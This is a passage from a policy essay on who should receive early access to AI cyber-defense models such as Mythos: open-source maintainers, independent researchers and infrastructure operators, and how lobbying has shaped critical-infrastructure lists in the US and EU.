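Article 24 doesn't require stewards to register either, so the developer would have to decide whether a foundation "ensures the viability" of a library. The Commission's July 2026 guidance has a part on open-source software, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and may help with borderline cases. But the guidance isn't binding, and most of the act applies only from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The head start from Mythos is likely to have ended well before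 then.

The definition also doesn't depend on the number of users. A foundation that supports an encryption library in millions of devices has the same status as one that supports a little-used invoicing tool. And the people who need to log in might not work for the steward, because many maintainers are volunteers or work for other companies.

A developer could accept steward status as one proof among several and ask each steward to name the maintainers who should get accounts. Projects without a steward would need some other proof, possibly a security attestation. Article 25 of the CRA, which the Eclipse Foundation quotes, lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to attest to the security of open-source software. An attestation would describe the product, though, so the developer would still have to check the person applying.

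### One repair for every user

The main argument for admitting maintainers is that they can fix a flaw once for everyone who uses their code. One example is a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library that encrypts connections. About 5 billion devices and applications use the library, including routers and military systems, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*.

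When a device connects to a server, the server presents a certificate, a digital identity document. Its issuer has signed a digest of the certificate, a string of numbers computed from its contents. If the digest is long enough, nobody can realistically make a different certificate that matches it. Affected versions of wolfSSL did not properly check the digest's size and type, so they could accept one that was too short to be safe. An attacker might then forge a certificate and pose as, for example, the server that sends a router its updates.

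Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the flaw. wolfSSL's developers released a corrected version, 5.9.1, on 8 April 2026, according to Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list. The flaw's public identifier was reserved nine days earlier, on 30 March (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-5194*, 2026). The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. CISA's entry in that record, dated 21 April, lists no exploitation.

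Fewer than 5 billion devices were exposed. wolfSSL recommended the update for copies of the library that check certificates and have a particular combination of signature methods switched on. I know of no count of those copies, but if they made up 1% of the total, the flaw would have affected 50 million devices and applications.

The repair reaches them in three steps:

1. wolfSSL's developers correct the library and release a new version.
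2. Each device maker builds that version into its firmware, the software that runs the device.
3. Each operator installs the new firmware.

Suppose 1,000 water utilities had been given Mythos and had all found this flaw before Carlini did. The first report to wolfSSL's developers would have been valuable, but the other 999 would have repeated it. None of the utilities could have fixed a controller whose firmware only the manufacturer can change. Giving Mythos to wolfSSL's developers alone could have led to the same repair.

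Operators have different work to do. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* advises them to isolate affected devices from the internet and ask suppliers for new firmware. Some old devices may never get the fix, so their owners can only isolate and monitor them. An AI model could help a utility find which of its devices contain wolfSSL, test whether an attacker could reach them and watch for suspicious connections. A list of infrastructure operators is therefore a reasonable way to decide who gets tools for testing and monitoring their own systems, but a poor way to decide who should search common software for flaws.

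Operators may need their tools most just after maintainers publish a fix, because attackers can study the fix to work out what the flaw was and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team calls the delay between publishing a fix and installing it the "patch gap". For wolfSSL the gap could last years, because the fix has to pass through so many device makers. An AI developer could give maintainers access first, and operators access shortly before the fix comes out.

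An outsider with a model found the wolfSSL flaw, so the case doesn't show that maintainers need a model to find flaws. The code is public, so anyone could have written a fix, but only wolfSSL's developers could put it into the official version that device makers use. They are also better placed than most maintainers, because wolfSSL sells commercial licences and can pay programmers. A volunteer might have taken much longer than nine days.

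The same commercial licences probably make wolfSSL a manufacturer under the CRA, so it could not be a steward. Writing software doesn't bring it under NIS2. An AI developer that relied on these two lists would have had no formal reason to give early access to the people who made the repair.

### What outside researchers find

Before AI models became good at finding security flaws, outsiders reported a large share of those in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and in Firefox. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), outsiders sent 12,221 of the 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium from 2008 to 2022, or 48%, and 1,837 of the 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022, or 30%.

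Outsiders and employees also found significantly different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, 79% of outside reports concerned stable releases, the versions most people use, compared with 50% of internal reports. This difference matters because all the Chromium flaws that attackers were known to have exploited affected stable releases, although there were only 37 such flaws. Both browsers pay for reports, so outsiders probably contribute a smaller share of reports to projects that can't.

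The outsiders' share looks much smaller now. Google (2026) released Chrome 152 on 25 August with 327 security fixes. A copy of the release notes in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN865* (2026) credits outsiders with finding 1 of the 10 critical flaws and 10 of the 61 high-severity ones, or 15% of the combined total. The comparison with the older figures is rough because they cover reports of every severity over many years, while the new figure covers only the serious fixes in one release.

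The main reason for the fall is probably that Google is finding far more flaws itself. It used AI to fix 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Outsiders are still looking too, and by March 2026 Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Google changed its reward programme to favour reports that add to what its own tools find.

The outside reports in Chrome 152 still included six of the seven high-severity flaws reported from 29 July onwards. Seven is a small number, and the outsiders' share may partly reflect how Google schedules its fixes. Not all outsiders are independent researchers, as the credits include Mozilla and the security companies XBOW and depthfirst. The evidence supports access for people outside the company that owns the code, but it can't show how much of their contribution comes from independent researchers.

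Under the 2026 access rules, independent researchers had a harder time getting access from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Glasswing was for organisations, so between April and October a researcher working alone had no published way to apply for Mythos. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme had individual members by May, though those using its most permissive models had to adopt stronger account security from June.

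Since October, researchers have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as "internal use", so a researcher doesn't need the extra approval that a firm needs to serve clients. Defense Access covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, but exploit development belongs to the next tier, which is only for organisations. The two activities can be hard to tell apart in practice. Chrome's automated triage, for example, looks for a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw works, and for some flaws the most convincing demonstration is an exploit.

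A researcher could set up a company to apply for the higher tier. Anthropic accepts a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability as evidence of a testing firm's skill, if the credit is in the firm's own name. The company would also have to meet that tier's security requirements, which are a lot of work for one person. No public figures appear to exist on how many individuals have applied or been turned down.

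### Whether to trust an individual

Individuals warrant more caution than companies. A company has a registration number, an address and usually a website that has existed for years. Anthropic's photo ID and selfie checks confirm an individual's identity but reveal little about their intentions.

An employer can also supervise its staff, keep its own records and dismiss someone who misuses a tool. If an employee causes damage, the victim may be able to sue the company. When a lone researcher sells an exploit, the AI developer may be the only organisation that could have noticed.

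A good reputation in open source doesn't prove good intentions. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years, become a maintainer and then added the backdoor. A rule that gave powerful models to every maintainer would give attackers another reason to infiltrate projects this way.

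The reply is that an employer is also a weak safeguard. The hospital group with shared passwords has thousands of employees and a legal designation, and it couldn't tell which of them had misused its account. Approval for an individual researcher covers one person, so misuse is easier to trace. Independent researchers may also have a longer public record than a company's new employee, such as years of reporting flaws that software makers confirmed.

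Excluding researchers also protects less than it seems to. As Mussington's Chrome example suggests, attackers can find flaws with models that anyone can download, so strict rules mostly affect people who are willing to prove their identity.

I think the case for admitting maintainers is stronger than the case for researchers, because an AI developer can restrict a maintainer's use of the tool to code the maintainer already controls. Jia Tan could have used such access to find flaws in xz Utils and keep quiet about them, but a malicious maintainer can already add new ones. Researchers examine other people's code, so the same restriction would make the tool useless to them.

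A developer can instead limit what users receive from the model. Anthropic argues that the risk is highest with direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model, and much lower if users receive only a specific result, such as a patch. A patch may be enough for a maintainer who wants to repair a library, but a researcher may need to ask the model follow-up questions to show that a suspected flaw is real. Giving direct access to researchers with a confirmed record of reporting flaws, and logging their use, seems a fair compromise.

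### Ways to get access in late 2026

Maintainers and researchers now have several ways to get help from the two companies, none of which requires an infrastructure designation.

| Route | Who can use it | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | The Linux Foundation, as a partner | Mythos models | Other projects can't join through it |
| OSS Scanner | Projects that opt in | Free periodic scans | Reports may contain errors |
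| Defender Advantage Fund | Organisations that help maintainers | $35 million in Claude credits | A few large grants at first |
| Codex for Open Source | Core maintainers | ChatGPT Pro, credits and perhaps a security tool | OpenAI chooses case by case |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Mythos models with fewer safeguards | No exploit development |

The Linux Foundation hosts some of the world's most widely used software, so its single place in Glasswing can help many people. But the foundation can't represent every open-source project. In June, Anthropic named maintainers of critical open-source software as a priority for further expansion, which suggests it also saw a gap in coverage.

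Foundations can share the benefits of AI security tools with their projects without giving every maintainer an account. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the foundation built an AI pipeline to check one of its own systems against a security standard, then expanded it into a scanning service that any Apache project could use. A small Apache project can therefore get a scan without proving its importance to an AI company.

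OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, offers projects outside the foundations something similar. Each report contains a proof of concept, an explanation and possible patches. According to Johnson, the reports arrive faster than Anthropic's usual ones but may be inaccurate. Because Anthropic runs the model itself, it doesn't have to decide whether to trust the maintainer with direct access, but it must be sure that the person who receives a list of unrepaired flaws runs the project.

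The Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, gives credits to organisations that patch open-source software, automate the work or try to make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. A maintainer working alone would probably benefit only if one of those organisations chose her project. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and cash may be more useful than credits to a project that mainly lacks people.

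OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* gives individual core maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, including the coding tool Codex. After reviewing their case, OpenAI also gives some of them Codex Security, which looks for vulnerabilities and proposes patches. Under OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source Program Terms*, applicants may have to prove that they control the code, and can scan only code that they own or have permission to review. These conditions make the programme safer but of little help to independent researchers.

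Anthropic and OpenAI have both used popularity to judge a project's importance. In February Anthropic offered six months of a paid Claude plan to maintainers whose projects had at least 5,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, or a million downloads from npm, a store of JavaScript packages. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI asked for similar information but set no exact figures. OpenAI also invites maintainers who don't fit its criteria to explain why their project matters.

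These numbers are easy to check but can miss important code. Device makers build libraries like wolfSSL into firmware, and people who buy routers have no reason to star those libraries on GitHub. A better measure would be how many products contain the code. Chrome has more than 2,300 outside dependencies, and Google ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. If large software companies shared lists of their dependencies, a developer could find the components that appear on many of them and approach the maintainers, whether or not they had applied.

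### More reports than repairs

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
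| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more.

The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic may not know about every patch, many of the reports are recent, and some describe flaws that maintainers have good reason to leave unfixed. But the count covers only one company's reports, and a patched library doesn't protect users until they install it.

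False alarms seem to be a minor part of the problem. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94% as real, though the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review. If 6% of those were wrong, maintainers would have received about 190 false reports, compared with thousands of real ones. The error rate could be higher for the unreviewed findings, but maintainers would still have far more real flaws than they have been able to patch.

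The average project received between seven and eight reports, but some received many more. Anthropic's published records include 12 separate flaws in wolfSSL alone, and they exclude any whose details are still secret. Google says that sorting a single Chrome report used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more, before anyone started on a fix. Google now has AI tools that propose and test fixes and paid developers who review them, while volunteers have to do this work in their spare time.

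Anthropic tries to limit the pressure on maintainers by considering how many reports each already has, according to its *About this dashboard*, and it has held back many confirmed flaws because of limited capacity. But an attacker with a similar model could find a withheld flaw before the maintainer learns of it. Some projects have asked for everything the model found, including unreviewed findings, so the right pace of reporting differs between projects.

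EU law adds less to this workload than its timing might suggest. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September, three weeks after Anthropic announced its fund (TNW, 2026). They cover vulnerabilities only when attackers are actively exploiting them, so an ordinary flaw found by AI doesn't trigger them, and the act mostly doesn't apply to unpaid maintainers.

Other projects try to share the work. Google is a founding member of Akrites, a central clearinghouse for vulnerability reports that also has a security incident response team. Google and others have donated $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers respond to reports. If such a clearinghouse removes duplicate reports before they reach a project, it will become more useful as more people get access to the same models and find the same flaws.

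The backlog also affects how a developer should admit researchers. If the developer approved thousands of researchers and each reported a few flaws, volunteer maintainers could face a queue several times as long. The developer could ask researchers to include a tested patch with each report, since the model that found the flaw can often draft one. Maintainers would still have to review the patch, but they wouldn't have to write it from scratch.

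## How lobbying shapes the lists

The maintainers and small suppliers missing from the lists have few lobbyists to get them added. Companies with lobbyists have often used them to stay off such lists, because designation usually brings duties. If designation also brought early access, some of those companies would want to be listed.

### When a company changes sides

In an invented example, a government might designate two companies, a payment processor and a water company. Designation would cost each company €200,000 a year in audits, incident reports and legal advice, and the existing benefits, such as threat warnings, are worth €30,000 a year. Each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year, which early access would cut to 2%.

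| | Payment processor | Water company |
|---|---|---|
| Its own loss from a breach | €8m | €2m |
| Yearly value of early access to the company | €240,000 | €60,000 |
| Net value of designation today | −€170,000 | −€170,000 |
| Net value with early access | +€70,000 | −€110,000 |
| Loss to everyone else from a breach | €1m | €40m |

Staying off the list is currently worth up to €170,000 a year to either company. Once designation includes early access, the payment processor wants to be on the list and the water company still doesn't. A company starts to prefer being listed when its own loss from a breach is more than €170,000 ÷ 0.03, or about €5.7 million.

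Neither company takes the last row of the table into account in its decision. Early access for the water company would save other people an average of €1.2 million a year (3% of €40 million), compared with €30,000 for the payment processor. Lobbying would therefore add the payment processor to the list and remove the water company, even though the water company matters more to the public. Lawsuits and fines make real companies pay for some of the harm they do to others, which would narrow the gap.

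The length of the head start also affects whether a company wants to be listed. If the public gets the model after six months, early access is worth only €120,000 to the payment processor in the first year, so it would rather stay off the list.

A company does best if it gets the benefits without the duties, and trade groups ask for that. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reported that the same groups wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to drop its breach disclosure rule and Congress to keep a law on sharing threat information confidentially. The two requests are consistent, since a confidential warning can help defenders more than a public filing does. But they show why a government that attaches a benefit to a list should expect pressure to remove the duties.

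### The software exemption in the Section 9 list

In the history of the Section 9 list, the 2013 US list of infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic, an exemption was added to a text between drafts.

- On 28 September 2012 the White House (2012) sent agencies a draft executive order that told the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure at risk. It made no exception for any kind of technology.
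- On 17 October a White House official met the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large technology companies, to discuss the order. The council confirmed the meeting but gave no details, according to Nextgov's *Industry, administration meet on cyber order* (2012).
- On 21 November the White House began circulating a new draft. It barred the secretary from identifying "any commercial information technology products", as Techdirt's *Here We Go Again* (2012) reported after the draft leaked.
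- On 12 February 2013 President Obama signed the final order, which also exempted "consumer information technology services".

Techdirt was unsure what the exemption meant, but thought it could reassure technology companies that had worried about being listed. The Next Web (2012) quoted The Hill's report that the latest edits came after White House officials met technology trade associations and the US Chamber of Commerce to hear their recommendations. *The White House is Finalizing an Executive Order on Cybersecurity* (2012), by the law firm Carlton Fields, went further and called several new provisions "the direct result of meetings with private sector leaders".

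This is good evidence that industry influenced the order. The evidence that it asked for this particular sentence is weaker, because the council never disclosed its requests. Officials may also have had their own reason for the exemption, since a product like Windows runs in almost every sector and doesn't fit easily on a list of infrastructure.

The order changed in other ways that suited companies. The September draft and the leaked draft that Carlton Fields described in December both covered incidents that could have a "debilitating impact" on the nation. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 13636* (2013), requires "catastrophic regional or national effects", which is a higher bar. It also gives listed operators the reasons for their listing and a way to ask for reconsideration. The September draft had neither provision.

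Telecommunications companies, which could still be listed under Obama's cybersecurity order, complained that it left out Google and other technology companies, according to The Verge Today's *Why telcos are criticizing obama cybersecurity order google exclusion*. So companies also lobby over whether their rivals are listed.

If a developer used the list to decide who gets early access, the exemption for commercial software would exclude the companies that make it. Their trade groups would then have a reason to lobby against the exemption, which once protected them.

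### The 2022 bill and the NIS directives

In 2022 Congress nearly wrote a list of the most important operators into law. Two years earlier the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to propose a national cyber strategy, recommended giving "systemically important critical infrastructure" extra federal help in return for extra security duties. Utility Dive reports that executives from energy, finance and telecommunications helped shape the commission's recommendations, but doesn't specify which ones.

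In July 2022 the House of Representatives passed a version of the idea, sponsored by Representative Jim Langevin, as part of the annual defense bill. Banking groups and other trade associations objected that it would duplicate existing regulation. The final defense act, passed that December, left the provision out, probably in part because of these objections, though negotiators drop many House provisions from defense bills every year. In a 2024 memorandum, President Biden told CISA to draw up a list of such organisations anyway. The memorandum could not give CISA new powers to regulate them, so the listed companies avoided most of the duties in the House provision.

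In Europe, technology companies won a partial exemption from the first NIS directive. The European Commission's 2013 proposal would have covered social networks, search engines, cloud services, payment gateways, app stores and online shopping platforms. Technology trade groups argued that the law should concentrate on infrastructure that was truly critical, and in 2014 the European Parliament voted to remove these services. The final 2016 directive was a compromise that covered search engines, cloud services and online marketplaces (including app stores) under lighter rules, but left out social networks and payment gateways. NIS2 added social networks in 2022.

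The Commission had excluded software developers from its 2013 proposal, so companies that only write software did not need to win an exemption in those negotiations. The gap that keeps the pump-software company out of NIS2 dates from that first draft, so lobbying during the negotiations can't explain it.

NIS2 exempts the internet's root name servers, a high-consequence service that the Commission's 2020 proposal had covered. These servers direct a computer to the right registry when it looks up a web address. The RIPE NCC, a nonprofit in Amsterdam that runs one set of them, had asked for an exemption. It argued that the operators already cooperated globally and that EU regulation could encourage other governments to seek control too. The argument was serious, and the servers have many backups around the world. But an operator can't now qualify for an NIS2-based benefit by running a root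 server, even though the Commission had considered the service important enough to regulate.

### Who wants to be a sector

The dispute over election infrastructure was more about control than money. On 6 January 2017, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson designated voting machines, voter databases, polling places and related systems as critical infrastructure within the government facilities sector. Many state election officials had opposed the idea because they feared federal interference. In February, the National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution against the designation.

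DHS kept its designation of election systems as critical infrastructure. The designation brought no new federal regulations, and states could refuse the help it offered. By the middle of 2018 all fifty states had joined a new information-sharing centre for elections, so officials who had disliked the designation apparently wanted its benefits. In 2025 CISA stopped funding that centre. An operator that accepts a designation to get early access to AI cyber defense tools could similarly lose that access but remain designated.

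The space industry has so far failed to get itself designated a critical-infrastructure sector. In 2021 members of Congress introduced a bill to designate space systems, and in 2023 the successor to the Solarium Commission published a report in favour. President Biden kept the list at sixteen sectors in 2024. Former DHS official Matt Hayden, who took part in the campaign, told CyberScoop that the problem was "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because the agencies involved have to agree on which of them should lead. A dispute between agencies could therefore keep satellites off the list even if they are as critical as dams, which are on it.

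In August 2026, *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on the president to designate AI as a critical-infrastructure sector and on Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for AI infrastructure. The proposal includes duties as well as help, and it comes from an advocacy group rather than the companies that would have to meet those duties.

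The report uses four tests that CISA proposed in 2021 for recognising a sector:

- its assets, systems or networks serve common functions
- disrupting it would have debilitating effects
- existing rules and institutions don't manage its risks adequately
- it would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

AI companies could plausibly pass all four tests. But the proposed sector is very broad and includes chip factories, data centres and power generation built on a data-centre campus. The tests were also designed to determine whether an industry needs coordination. They don't rank its members or assess whether they could use a cyber tool safely.

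If AI were listed as a critical-infrastructure sector and developers gave early access to every listed sector, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a conflict of interest. The applicants they chose among could include their own chip suppliers and data-centre partners.

Hayden expects a turf war over who would lead an AI sector. Companies may have a faster route onto the list, since he also says CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors. A single official can act much more quickly than a dozen departments but is also easier to lobby.

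### The essential worker list of 2020

On 19 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, CISA published guidance on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure. The guidance advised states and cities on who should keep working during closures. Later that year, officials also used it to help decide who should get scarce vaccines first.

CISA revised the list repeatedly, and industries quickly asked to be on it. The first version did not list gun shops. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade group, pressed CISA to add them, and on 28 March the agency added firearm manufacturers, retailers and shooting ranges. Two days later New Jersey's governor let gun shops reopen by appointment, citing the federal guidance, though gun owners' groups were also suing the state.

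The guidance wasn't binding, but adding one line to it changed policy in a state whose governor had decided differently. Lobbying has more effect when others borrow a list, because a company that gets onto the original also gets onto every copy. If five AI developers used the same list of sectors, a trade group would need to get its sector added only once.

By December 2020 the list covered far more workers than the supply of vaccine could. The vaccine advisory committee of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that there were about 21 million healthcare workers and 87 million other essential workers, together about two thirds of the US labour force of 160 million. The committee put healthcare workers first and split the rest into about 30 million "frontline" workers, such as police officers, teachers and grocery staff, and 57 million others who would wait longer.

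Companies lobbied over that order too. Amazon asked the committee to vaccinate its warehouse, data-centre and grocery workers as early as appropriate, and Uber asked for priority for its drivers. The committee put grocery workers in the earlier group and most transport and logistics workers in the later one. Amazon's request may not explain the grocery workers' earlier place, because unions asked for the same thing and the workers' exposure to customers was a good reason by itself.

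Studies confirm that the list was a poor guide to who needed protection. *Who are the essential and frontline workers?* (Blau, Koebe and Meyerhofer, 2020) applied the March 2020 guidance to census data and found that essential workers were a large share of the labour force and much like the rest of it. Those who couldn't work from home earned less on average and had less education. Chen and colleagues (2021) found that deaths among working-age Californians from March to October 2020 were 22% higher than expected overall, but 39% higher among food and agriculture workers. The list could count both a programmer and a cook as essential, even though the cook was at much greater risk.

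No published study appears to measure how much lobbying changed the list. The gun-shop case is fairly strong evidence that it did for one industry, but most of the list's breadth may have come from its original purpose, which was to help officials decide who could go to work. For that decision, leaving out a vital job is a worse mistake than including an unimportant one. When the list was used for vaccines, including too many jobs also did harm, because each dose for a low-risk worker delayed somebody else's.

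Some states stopped using occupation to decide who got COVID-19 vaccines next. In February 2021, Connecticut dropped its plan to vaccinate essential workers next and went mostly by age, because age was simpler to check. An AI developer has no criterion as simple as age, but it could also drop a category it can't apply quickly.

### Lobbying for AI access in 2026

Companies and trade groups have already asked for early access, some directly from Anthropic and others through the government. Industrial technology companies complained about being excluded from Glasswing, and Nextgov/FCW reported in May that the process of giving them access was under way.

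The White House was an obvious target for lobbying because it appeared to have a say in who got access. In April it had reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, as 35 members of Congress noted in a letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Anthropic still expanded Glasswing on 2 June, after talks with the government. It is not publicly known whether officials changed their minds, or why.

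Community banks ran the best-documented campaign. Their trade group, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), reported that in April it set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states and raised its concerns with members of Glasswing. ICBA's members worried that large banks had gotten an early look at Mythos, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*.

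On 14 May ICBA and nine other trade groups wrote to urge federal action on AI-driven cyber risk. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which named community banks among the operators that agencies should help. The same day ICBA (2026) thanked the administration for "adopting elements of our joint AI action plan" and said the order reflected its call for a voluntary clearinghouse.

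The published letter only partly supports this claim. The American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), which gives the full text, asks for AI-driven security, more cooperation between government and industry, and a plan for training workers. It doesn't mention a clearinghouse or ask for small banks to get restricted models. ICBA may have asked for a clearinghouse elsewhere, since the signatories had prepared more specific actions for each recommendation and ICBA also refers to meetings with officials. The wording of ICBA's statement is close to the order's, but ICBA wrote it after the order came out.

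The order also names rural hospitals and local utilities. A healthcare group signed the May letter, but no utility association did, so officials must have had at least one other reason for choosing their examples. ICBA probably helped get community banks named. The evidence that it was responsible for the clearinghouse is much weaker.

In their 13 May letter, the 35 members of Congress asked for something closer to an eligibility list. They proposed a voluntary framework for AI companies to give vetted defenders early access, with priority for security engineers at major companies that make browsers, phones and networking products. They also asked the government to encourage free or cheap access for qualified open-source maintainers, and to consider accrediting defenders.

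*Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, likewise creates a voluntary framework for choosing trusted partners, but it omits the rules on eligibility, vetting and revocation that the members of Congress had requested in their letter. The similar wording can't prove that the letter prompted the framework. Even if the letter did, officials kept the discretion that it would have limited.

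After the government restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, urged it to reverse the decision. The signatories included security researchers and executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that other leading models had the same problem Amazon had found in the public model. Two weeks later the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of US institutions. The timing suggests the campaign may have helped, but the government kept the restriction on the public model, Fable 5, which was the signatories' main concern.

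The AI companies lobby too. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI and Anthropic joined an open letter calling for AI-powered defense that infrastructure operators could use. The letter also called for governments to fund cyber defense. This may be good advice, but some of the money would go to companies that sell the tools.

Infrastructure operators also have a new coalition that could help its members get access. Nine large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Southern Company, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February. The alliance plans to advise policymakers, and its chairman leads cybersecurity policy at JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among Glasswing's named first partners. This connection is weak evidence of influence, because the alliance began two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Utility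 Dive describes its work as planning for crises that hit several sectors at once, with no mention of AI access.

### What lobbyists know

A government that refused to hear from lobbyists would make worse lists, because companies can tell officials things they can't easily find out themselves, such as which controllers a water utility uses or why a hospital can't install a patch. The alliance plans to study which organisations support essential services in several sectors. The study would be very useful to a developer choosing which defenders get early access, provided it also covered suppliers that aren't alliance members.

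Lobbyists sometimes provide information that weakens their own requests. ICBA's *Artificial Intelligence & Community Banking* explains that community banks rely heavily on outside vendors and have small technology teams. If so, giving Mythos to a vendor that runs software for 500 community banks could protect them better than giving it to each bank. ICBA is working with OpenAI on access for the banks themselves, which makes more sense for monitoring their own networks than for repairing a vendor's code.

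Lobbying distorts the lists mainly because small suppliers and volunteer maintainers are largely absent from it. The alliance wants members with the resources to contribute to its projects, though it also plans to consult small utilities. A software company with 25 staff can't send someone to Washington for a week, and a volunteer maintainer usually has no trade group. Officials who hear only from large companies will get a misleading picture of where the risk lies, even if everything they hear is accurate.

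Incumbents may also benefit from the process itself. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, broadly approved of the June order but warned in American Banker that its voluntary review of new models could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies. His warning was about AI developers, but a defender that already knows the officials who pick trusted partners would have a similar advantage.

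Information that others can check deserves more weight than a general claim to be critical. If a supplier says that 40 water companies run its software, a developer can ask those companies. A trade group's claim that its whole industry is essential is harder to test, and almost every trade group could make it.

### Limiting the influence

Outsiders can't tell whether an organisation got its place through merit or contacts, and this is the problem that published criteria would help with most. In September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged President Trump to publish the confidential framework behind the June order. Publication would let journalists ask why an unlikely company got in. To protect sensitive details, the members of Congress suggested publishing the criteria for identifying important software but sharing the resulting map only with vetted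 organisations.

Publishing the criteria won't stop companies from lobbying over them. The Section 9 order required "consistent, objective criteria", and the next sentence exempted commercial technology products. A government could reduce this problem by publishing its drafts and the requests it received for changes. If the White House had done this in 2012, the origin of the exemption would be clear.

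Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad choice. They also make each place on the list less valuable, as the payment processor's six-month head start showed, so companies have less reason to fight over it. But every renewal gives lobbyists another chance, and a hospital can't train staff for a tool it might lose in three months. A reasonable rule would grant access for six months or a year, renew it automatically if the holder still meets the criteria, and require a review of the criteria on a fixed date. CISA's essential worker guidance shows why the criteria need review, because it was written for closures but was still in use when vaccines were scarce.

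An appeal helps an organisation that officials overlooked, but it can become a second round of lobbying. Pennsylvania let businesses that it closed in March 2020 ask for waivers and received more than 42,000 requests in about two weeks. The state's auditor general later found that officials had treated similar businesses inconsistently. A developer could avoid some of this lobbying and inconsistency by allowing one short written appeal based on the published criteria, reviewed by someone who didn't make the first decision, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks. It should also accept appeals from organisations left off the list.

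None of these safeguards helps organisations that never hear about the programme. Letting operators nominate their suppliers would help them. The pump-software company's 40 customers could nominate it, so it wouldn't need a lobbyist.

Separating the duties of designation from benefits such as early access would protect the lists from lobbying. If early access depends on being designated an essential entity, a company may seek designation to get the tool and then press for lighter rules because it is small. The Independent Community Bankers of America has already asked, in comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that community banks not face the same AI governance demands as the largest banks. That request is reasonable, and small banks may still need help with cyber defense. A developer that also accepts other evidence that a company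 should get early access can help them without giving anyone a reason to lobby for changes to the regulator's list.

Participation can create risks for banks even when the government adds no duties. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported a lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by giving their vulnerabilities to the federal clearinghouse. If that risk is real, cautious banks may stay away from a programme their trade group says it asked for. Congress could protect information that banks submit in good faith, but the protection should not cover a bank that learns of a serious flaw and does not fix it.
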